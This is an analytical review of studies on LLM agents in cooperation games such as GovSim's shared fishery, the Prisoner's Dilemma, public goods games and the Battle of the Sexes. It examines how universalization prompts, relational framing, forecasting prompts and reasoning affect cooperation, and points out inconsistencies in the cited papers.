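The pattern is the same as in the original study, and some of the gains are larger. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B lasted the full year with the universalization sentence, compared with 8 months in the original.

Each model had only three runs with the sentence and three without it. If the sentence made no difference and three of the six runs were going to survive anyway, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were all the runs with the sentence. But four models went from no surviving runs without the sentence to three out of three with it, which chance can't plausibly explain.

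GPT-4o-mini's agents seem to have used the stated limit as a quota. Without the universalization sentence, each agent took 20 tons and the lake was empty after a month. With it, every agent in every run caught exactly 120 tons, or 10 per month. The two Llama 3 models behaved differently. Llama 3 8B's agents never exceeded their share of the sustainable catch, but they averaged only 5.5 tons a month. This extra caution could be a response to the moral idea or just to a warning that the lake might shrink.

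The original study tested universalization in the fishery, the pasture and the polluted river, and the gains were largest in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues confirmed the result in the fishery, which they chose partly because they believed the original study had tested universalization only there.

Their article also contains several contradictions. According to the text, Qwen2.5-0.5B survived half the simulation with the sentence while Qwen2.5-7B got worse, but the table shows that the larger model improved a great deal. One caption mentions a "single-run approach", although the same table gives standard deviations. Some baseline catches are also impossible. Five models supposedly lasted one month in every run, yet their agents caught between 26 and 33 tons on average, and a lake with 100 tons of fish can provide only 20 tons per agent in the first month. Either some of these runs lasted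 longer than the table indicates or the catches are wrong. If the runs lasted longer, the sentence's effect on models such as GPT-3.5 would be somewhat smaller than 11 months.

### Which part of the sentence helps

Silverio and colleagues repeated the GovSim experiments with small open models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They also found that the universalization sentence improved performance, but after further analysis they attributed most of the improvement to the numerical instruction. They then tried prompts based on a wider range of social reasoning, and those with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

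This is the most direct evidence against the moral interpretation of the original result. If the idea of universalization had produced most of the effect, an abstract version should have worked nearly as well as the numerical one. The comparison alone doesn't establish that a number without the ethical idea would be enough, since the numerical prompt also contains that idea.

van Erven and colleagues found that the importance of the number depends on the model. They tested universalization prompts with different levels of abstraction, as well as a prompt based on the veil of ignorance. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. GovSim's agents all have the same position, so the veil leads to much the same answer as universalization, an equal and sustainable share for everyone. Neither idea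 tells an agent how many tons that is.

Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones did better when the limits were only implied. One likely reason is that newer models can work out the limit themselves. An abstract principle would have done little to help a model like Claude 3 Haiku, which could rarely calculate the threshold. Llama 3 70B could calculate it but overfished anyway, so a principle might have been enough if it had led the model to do the calculation before choosing a catch. Testing both kinds of model with all four prompts would show whether this explanation is right.

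Newer models may do well with an abstract prompt because they would have done well without it. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained to reason outperformed general-purpose models of similar size in GovSim, but used more compute. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, could sustain the resource. If a model already preserves the lake with the base prompt, we can't tell from its results whether adding a principle helps.

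### Taking out the trash

The choice of story can matter as much as the universalization sentence. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where trash accumulates and agents must spend their own time and resources to remove it. If the trash reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable and the run ends. The agents did not receive the universalization sentence.

Eight of the 11 models tested kept the house livable for 12 months in every run, but only three had lasted 12 months in every run of the fishery. GPT-4o-mini went from 1 month to 12, the same gain it got from the universalization sentence.

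Curvo and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain of the same size. They describe the two scenarios as mathematically equivalent, but naming a large number is greedy in the fishery and generous in the house. A simpler possible explanation is therefore that the models name large amounts without much thought, which would ruin the lake but save the house.

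The results of the eight models that failed in the fishery fit this explanation well.

| Model | Fishery: catches above the limit | House: survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini** | 100% | 12 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 100% | 11 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 87% | 12 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 53% | 8 |
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | 17% | 0 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B's percentage in the fishery is what would result if one agent's huge catch ended each run while the other agents stayed within the limit. In the house, where small amounts are the selfish choice, the model failed immediately. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in both scenarios, so they must have adapted the amount to the situation. For the other models, success in the house is weak evidence of cooperation. A scenario in which both very large and very small amounts cause a collapse would be a better test.

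The article's text lists only Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B as exceptions, which implies that Llama 2 7B succeeded, but the table gives Llama 2 7B 11 months and a survival rate of 0.3. That rate also suggests three runs per model rather than the five specified in the methods section for new experiments, because five runs could produce 0.2 or 0.4 but not 0.3.

Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. In one DeepSeek-V3 run, they agreed that everyone would remove 12 units a month and that one of them, in rotation, would remove 5 more. Universalization is awkward to apply to this kind of arrangement because "What if everyone removed 12 units?" has a different answer from "What if everyone followed the rotation?", and a prompt that compares only equal amounts would omit the second question.

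Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery prompts into Japanese, expecting that text from a more collectivist culture might encourage cooperation. Survival times hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months and GPT-4o-mini still lasted one, while GPT-4o lasted 11 months in the table and 12 in a figure caption. They conclude that language made no significant difference, but DeepSeek-V3's agents caught 86 tons each instead of 119, and GPT-4o's caught 87 instead of 71. A Japanese speaker only partly checked the machine-translated instructions, so these differences could come from the translation rather than culture.

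### Mixed groups and an outdated number

In another experiment, Curvo and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, which had not preserved the lake, with models that had. The agents' prompts again did not include the universalization sentence.

| Group | Survival time (months) | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| **4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini** | 12 | 100% |
| **3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini** | 6.3 | one run in three |
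| **2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini** | 1 | 0% |
| **1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini** | 1.3 | 0% |
| **4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini** | 3.7 | 0% |

The agents can't talk until they have made their first catch, so a majority of overfishing agents can ruin the lake before anyone can object. When the lake survived the first month, GPT-4o-mini usually reduced its catch after the discussion. Curvo and colleagues interpret this as the stronger models influencing the weaker one. That may be right, but groups of only GPT-4o-mini always collapsed in the first month, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o-mini would have reduced its catch as much after talking to copies of itself.

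In one of the published conversations, the group agreed on the wrong limit. In the first month, four DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 10 tons each and Luke, who ran on GPT-4o-mini, caught 20. Kate said that if everyone caught 10 tons, the remaining 50 would double to 100. The group agreed, and the next month four agents took 10 tons each and Emma took 6.

Kate's calculation is correct for a full lake. But Luke's extra 10 tons had left only 40 tons to regrow, so the lake held 80, and the sustainable catch was 8 tons each. If all five had kept to 10 tons every month, the stock would have gone like this:

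| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stock at the start (tons)** | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| **Total catch (tons)** | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

The lake would be empty in the fourth month, after an average catch of 36 tons per agent. The groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents lasted 3.7 months and caught 32 tons per agent, so they may have made this mistake. Curvo and colleagues report that the agents in the DeepSeek-V3 groups took less than usual when necessary to prevent a collapse.

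The universalization sentence would have protected the agents from the mistake because the program recalculates the limit every month. In the second month, the limit would have been 8 tons. This is an advantage over a limit that agents agree on once, and it comes entirely from the number.

### Friends, enemies and neutral colleagues

Adding a few lines about the agents' relationships can also determine whether the lake survives. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's rules and chat but added a description of how the fishermen regard each other. For example, the prompt might give John's attitude towards Kate as 1, the most positive score, and towards Jack as −1, the most negative. It then instructs the agents to consider these attitudes in all their decisions. Other versions describe how much the agents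 trust each other's statements or how far they follow each other's proposals.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with five runs for each arrangement of relationships. They combined GovSim's measures into a score from 0 to 100. Survival time, survival rate and avoiding overfishing each count for a quarter of the score, and the agents' total catch and how equally they share it make up the last quarter.

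The table shows how much higher groups of three scored when all their relationships were positive than when all were negative.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | +81 | +81 | +82 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | +68 | +39 | +78 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | +37 | +37 | +38 |
| **Qwen-3-32B** | +25 (uncertain) | +50 | −21 (uncertain) |

Since the maximum is 100, GPT-4.1's groups with negative relationships can't have scored more than about 20. In groups of five, GPT-4.1's score with positive relationships was close to its score with no description of relationships, so the large difference seems to come mainly from hostility lowering its score rather than from friendship making it more cooperative.

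Llama 3.3 70B gained from positive relationships in several arrangements, but the amount depended on details with no obvious connection to fishing. When the prompt described agents as following each other's proposals, groups of five gained 41 points if the stated relationships formed a chain, 27 if they formed a star around one agent, and almost nothing if they formed a tree. All the agents could talk to each other in every case.

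In 11 of 12 comparisons, three agents scored lower when told that they were neutral towards each other than without that statement, although it gave them no reason to overfish. This is the most important result for anyone testing universalization, because text about the other agents can evidently change behaviour even when it contains no moral idea or useful information.

A difference in survival between the base prompt and a prompt with an extra sentence could come from the added length or the mention of other agents, rather than from the principle or limit in the sentence. To test this, the four-prompt test would need a fifth prompt, with a sentence of similar length that mentions the other agents but neither appeals to a principle nor gives a limit. If this sentence also changed survival, researchers would have to subtract that effect before attributing any change to universalization.

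Shen and colleagues also had groups of three different models debate questions with known answers. In one series, the researchers prompted the agents either to follow each other's recommendations or to go against them. Agents prompted to follow resolved 77% of initial disagreements with a unanimous answer, compared with 34% for agents prompted to oppose each other. But their unanimous answers were correct less often, 58% of the time compared with 67%. More agreement helps in GovSim only if the group agrees on a sustainable catch, and the 10-ton limit at the half-recovered lake shows that a group may agree on an unsustainable one.

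Unequal power is another obstacle. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar game in which four agents draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal. The GovSim sentence presupposes that everyone can take the same amount and that equal shares are the natural solution. An agent with special powers would have to imagine everyone acting as it does, which can't happen.

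### Someone has to know the number

One could reply that the prompt is still about universalization even when it gives agents the number. The collective consequences of fishing are easy to miss because no single catch looks harmful, and the sentence makes them visible, much as a published fishing quota does. If the aim is to keep the lake full of fish, it hardly matters whether the agents or someone else did the arithmetic.

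This is a good defence of the sentence as a practical tool, but a less convincing one of the claim that moral reasoning makes agents cooperate, because GPT-4o-mini could have caught exactly 10 tons a month without any such reasoning. A developer who knows the safe limit could also do more than mention it. The developer could instruct the agents to stay below it, or have the program reject larger catches, which would stop even an agent that ignores the prompt.

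A principle would be most useful where nobody has calculated a limit, or where the calculation is wrong. Suppose the fish left in the lake increase by only half each month, but the prompt's writer believes they double. The prompt will give a limit of half the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full, while the true limit is a third of the stock, or 6.7 tons per agent. Agents who take exactly the stated amount will shrink the stock by a quarter each month. It will fall below 5 tons after 11 months, even though the program updates the limit each time.

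Agents with a principle-only prompt could avoid this if they had the true growth rate or detected from the monthly reports that the lake was shrinking, but they would have to calculate the limit themselves.

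## How newer and reasoning models behave without the prompt

SCoT prompts a model to write down a forecast of its partner's move before it chooses its own. Many recent models write at length before every answer, so they may make such forecasts without being prompted. In the inspection game, GPT-5 without SCoT earned about as much as GPT-4.1 with it. How much SCoT can still help such models depends on how they play when they are given only the rules and the history, and on whether their extra reasoning makes them cooperate more or less.

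### Coordinating in the Battle of the Sexes

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, using Akata and colleagues' prompt format. The games included their Battle of the Sexes, with the same payoffs of 10 and 7. Across the six coordination games, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and Affonso concludes that recent models coordinate about equally well.

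We can't tell from these averages whether the models take turns. They include matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so two good players match only half the time. Affonso gives no separate result for the Battle of the Sexes, although the design had every model play it against the partner that GPT-4 failed to follow, a program that alternates between the options.

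Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, report results for the game separately, for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Two copies of a model played ten rounds in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. In half the games, each agent could send one message before every round. The prompts also gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, so the results don't show how the models play by default.

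Without messages, GPT-4o agents almost never matched in the first round but matched moderately often by the end. One would expect this if both players start with their own favourite and then adjust. Llama 4 Maverick improved only a little.

GPT-4o matched less often with messages than without them, even though an agent can use a message to announce its next move so that its partner doesn't have to predict it. GPT-4o's English messages averaged about 500 characters, long enough to propose a whole schedule of turns. Llama 4 Maverick's coordination declined slightly over the ten rounds. The intervals are wide, but a lack of information about the partner's plans was evidently not the only reason these models failed.

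Messages had a larger effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least for Llama 4 Maverick, which cooperated more steadily with messages in most settings. GPT-4o defected more and more over the ten rounds, with or without messages.

### Cooperation varies far more than coordination

Cooperation rates in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates combine ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. The table also shows how often each model cooperated right after its partner had cooperated or defected, and in the last two of ten rounds.

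| Model | All rounds | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 72% | 93% | 5% | 56% | 57% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69% | 89% | 9% | 61% | 32% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56% | 78% | 3% | 54% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 54% | 72% | 2% | 47% | 2% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36% | 63% | 0.4% | 30% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

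Most of these models respond to the partner's last move much as GPT-4 did, rewarding cooperation and hardly ever forgiving a defection. GPT-4 played the tenth and last round like any other, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped cooperating in that round, when their partner could no longer punish them. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating, and Affonso suggests that its training made it value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that it may simply not reason backward from the last round.

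Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models.

Comparisons between large and small models are less reliable because the two groups played different partners. The nine frontier models played only fixed programs, with one trial per combination, while the other 16 also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to each move at the same rates as before, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, closing almost half of the gap to Opus. However, partners' moves depend partly on how the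 model treats them.

Extra reasoning made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of choices in its standard mode and 39.3% in its thinking mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its standard model V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), mainly because it cooperated after 23% of its partners' defections, compared with 9% for V3. The standard models could also write out reasons before choosing, so these comparisons are between some reasoning and more reasoning.

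### A forecast without the prompt

Cooperation rates don't show whether a model forecasts its partner's moves. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of written reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0. The prompt included an instruction to get the highest total over 30 rounds but no instruction to forecast the partner's moves.

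In round 14 of one game, Qwen estimated from the history that its partner had about a 0.5 probability of cooperating. It then calculated that defecting would earn 5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3 points on average and cooperating 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it defected. Qwen followed SCoT's procedure without being prompted to. It ignored how its own move would affect the partner's later ones. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often Qwen reasoned this way.

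The partners were programs that cooperate with a probability depending on both players' last moves. Generous ones always cooperate after the model cooperates and sometimes cooperate after it defects. Extortionate ones only sometimes cooperate after the model cooperates and never cooperate after a defection. One can calculate a model's long-run average payoff per round from the published probabilities.

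| Partner | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly generous** | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| **Mildly generous** | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| **Mildly extortionate** | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| **Strongly extortionate** | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Cooperating earns more than defecting against all four, so the one-round calculation costs Qwen points whichever partner it meets.

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not produce the highest total. Their main measure is the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones. This difference rose from 0.53 to 0.80 for Qwen, because Qwen now kept cooperating with generous partners. It stayed slightly below zero for Llama 3.1 8B, a model without reasoning training.

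The measure gives higher scores to humanlike play, which includes punishing extortion, but Qwen was prompted to earn points. Even with the reminder, its cooperation with extortionate partners collapsed, although continuing to cooperate would have earned it about twice as much or more. The reminder therefore made Qwen reciprocate more reliably but did not make it maximize its total. Jung and colleagues describe the reminder as working on reasoning models in general, but Qwen3-8B was the only reasoning model they tested it on.

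If other reasoning models play like this, prompting them to forecast the partner's moves would be redundant. Asking them how the partner will respond later would help more.

### More reasoning steps, less cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that deliberation can reduce cooperation. The title borrows a phrase from research on people, which found that those who decided faster gave more. In the paper's public goods game, four players each have 100 points and either keep them or contribute them to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. Each contribution of 100 points therefore gives every player 50, including the contributor. In a single round, a player earns more by keeping its points, whatever the others do, but all four earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

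GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 single-round games when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado required it to write a fixed number of reasoning steps first, the rate had dropped steeply once the requirement reached five or six steps, and it was 33% at 15 steps.

The number of steps may not be the only cause. In the researchers' example of a five-step answer, GPT-4o compared the results of contributing and keeping, then considered uncertainty and made sure its choice served its own interest. The prompt hadn't told it to pursue its own interest, so GPT-4o may have added a selfish goal while filling in the required steps.

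In another test, Li and Shirado let GPT-4o answer, then asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 58%. SCoT also asks the model to consider the outcomes of its actions, after it forecasts its partner's move. In a social dilemma, that step could lower cooperation regardless of the forecast's effect.

They also compared four pairs of standard and reasoning models, with 100 single-round games for each model.

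| Standard → reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o → o1** | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking** | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 → R1** | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking** | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses the same model with reasoning off and on. Cooperation there fell by only 4 to 6 points. The other pairs are separately trained models, so training could explain some of their large differences, rather than deliberation during the game.

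Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them in advance that it would repeat. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points and groups of o1 earned 740. These numbers appear to be the group's total gain over what it would have had if no one contributed. Full cooperation would gain 4,000 points, so the numbers imply contribution rates of about 98% and 19%.

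In groups with two agents of each model, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding (benefiting from the pool without contributing), but less than they would have earned in a fully cooperative group. Over time, o1 contributed more and GPT-4o contributed less, and group contributions ended below 50%.

### Free-riding when agents can punish

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models this option. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each round went as follows:

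1. Each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't.
2. It received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The group's contributions grew by 60%, and its members shared them equally.
3. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on others. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three.

The prompts don't give the agents a goal. With sanctions available, an agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes all their tokens and nobody spends on sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributes. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round where it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

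| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| **o1-preview (one run)** | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
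| **o3-mini, high effort (one run)** | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that others gave about 10 tokens anyway, so contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Like Qwen, it had predicted the other players' contributions and used the prediction to free-ride.

Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what we would expect if deliberation itself caused selfishness. But the high setting also had more free-riders than the other two and was run only once, so these figures don't support a firm trend in either direction.

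High contributions didn't guarantee high earnings. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, probably because its agents spent so many tokens on punishment. They punished almost as often as they rewarded, whereas GPT-4o's agents only rewarded.

### Telling models to maximize their own points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in single rounds of four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. All except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, so the difference between standard and reasoning models had largely disappeared in these tests.

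Two of the defecting models count as non-reasoning. Qwen3-30B still wrote out a chain of thought because the researchers prompted it to. Gemini 3 Flash, in its non-reasoning mode, returned only a decision, and was the only model to defect without writing anything first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on earlier models' written reasoning, which would teach even a model that answers directly to choose as if it had deliberated.

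The prompts in *CoopEval* also told every model to maximize its own points, unlike Li and Shirado's. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemmas but played the cooperative action only about half the time in *CoopEval*. The instruction and the chain of thought both differed between the two studies, so either could explain the drop. Defecting in a single round is the right choice for a model told to maximize its own points.

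The same models can cooperate when a game is repeated. In *CoopEval*, GPT-5.2's average payoff rose from 14% to 59% when the same players met repeatedly, on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

### Changing the game instead of the prompt

A prompt leaves the payoffs as they are, so an agent that calculates well may still defect. Its user also has to want to add the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues instead changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player:

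- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator, which follows a plan that everyone knows, such as cooperating only if everyone has delegated.
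- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract is the clearest example of how players can cooperate without predicting each other's moves. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose both players agree to give the other 2 points if they defect. A lone defector now keeps 1 point and its partner gets 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel and each still has 1. Whatever the partner does, cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

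The agents had to write the mediators and contracts themselves and then vote on them. The table gives the average payoff over all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully. For the last column, the researchers simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
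| **Single round** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single-round games, switching to models that earn higher payoffs eliminates the last cooperators. In games with repetition, mediation or contracts, it eliminates the models that handle the rules badly, and cooperation becomes almost complete. The models mostly cited their own payoffs to explain their choices, so they didn't need a moral appeal to cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash performed about equally well with and without reasoning.

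In theory, repetition and the fuller reputation system can support cooperation just as well as contracts can, if play is likely to continue. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing grim trigger does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is 50% or more, and the chance here was 80%. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the players have to find the better one.

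A prompt about the partner looks most promising under reputation rules. Models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations under these rules, far more than under the others. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Asking models to predict a partner's moves from its record might reduce the uncertainty, or it might only help them identify who is safe to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test such a prompt.

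### What a prompt about the partner could still add

These results fit SCoT's different effects on GPT-4 in the two games. A model that reasons about its own points tends to find the best reply for the current round, and that reply depends on predicting the partner's move only in the Battle of the Sexes.

Researchers have tested the parts of this explanation separately. Li and Shirado varied the reasoning steps within one model, in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. Akata and colleagues added SCoT to one model in both kinds of game. Neither study varied the reasoning steps and the forecast together, so it remains a conjecture that reasoning models gain less from SCoT because they already forecast. The small rise in joint cooperation with human partners also doesn't fit a model that replies selfishly to its forecasts.

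Prediction prompts may add little for newer models in simple matching games. With the base prompt, Kang's Qwen 3.5-27B agents matched in every late round of the Battle of the Sexes, so SCoT couldn't improve on that. GPT-5.4 gained from a predict-then-act prompt as the hider in hide-and-seek, so newer models may benefit mainly where the partner is hard to predict.

Van Erven and colleagues found that in GovSim, reasoning models preserved the shared resource better than standard models of similar size. It can still be true that reasoning makes models selfish, because depleting the resource is usually a mistake even for a selfish agent. A model that calculates better avoids this mistake, but in a single public goods round it also works out that it earns more by keeping its points.

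This can't be the whole explanation, since o1-mini kept free-riding over 15 rounds even though its groups would have earned more by contributing. GovSim also instructs agents to maximize their long-run gain and lets them talk, which that game does not. Announcing GovSim's final month would test whether reasoning models conserve fish only because the stock will be worth more later. If so, they should empty the lake in that month, much as Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in round ten.

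The prompts have been tested on older models than those used to study unprompted play. In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still illustrate SCoT with the GPT-4 result. Kang used Qwen 3.5-27B and the hide-and-seek study used GPT-5.4, which are more recent, but both models were available by the spring of 2026. For universalization, the newest model that Curvo and colleagues tested was DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and Silverio used small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Cooperation rates have shifted so much between model generations that none of these results can replace a test on a current model.

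Affonso's published data already include half of such a test for SCoT, in the games where 25 models played the Battle of the Sexes against the alternating program without being asked for a forecast. Running the same games with SCoT, on models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 that can play with or without extended thinking, would show whether the forecast still helps a model that has already thought about its move.
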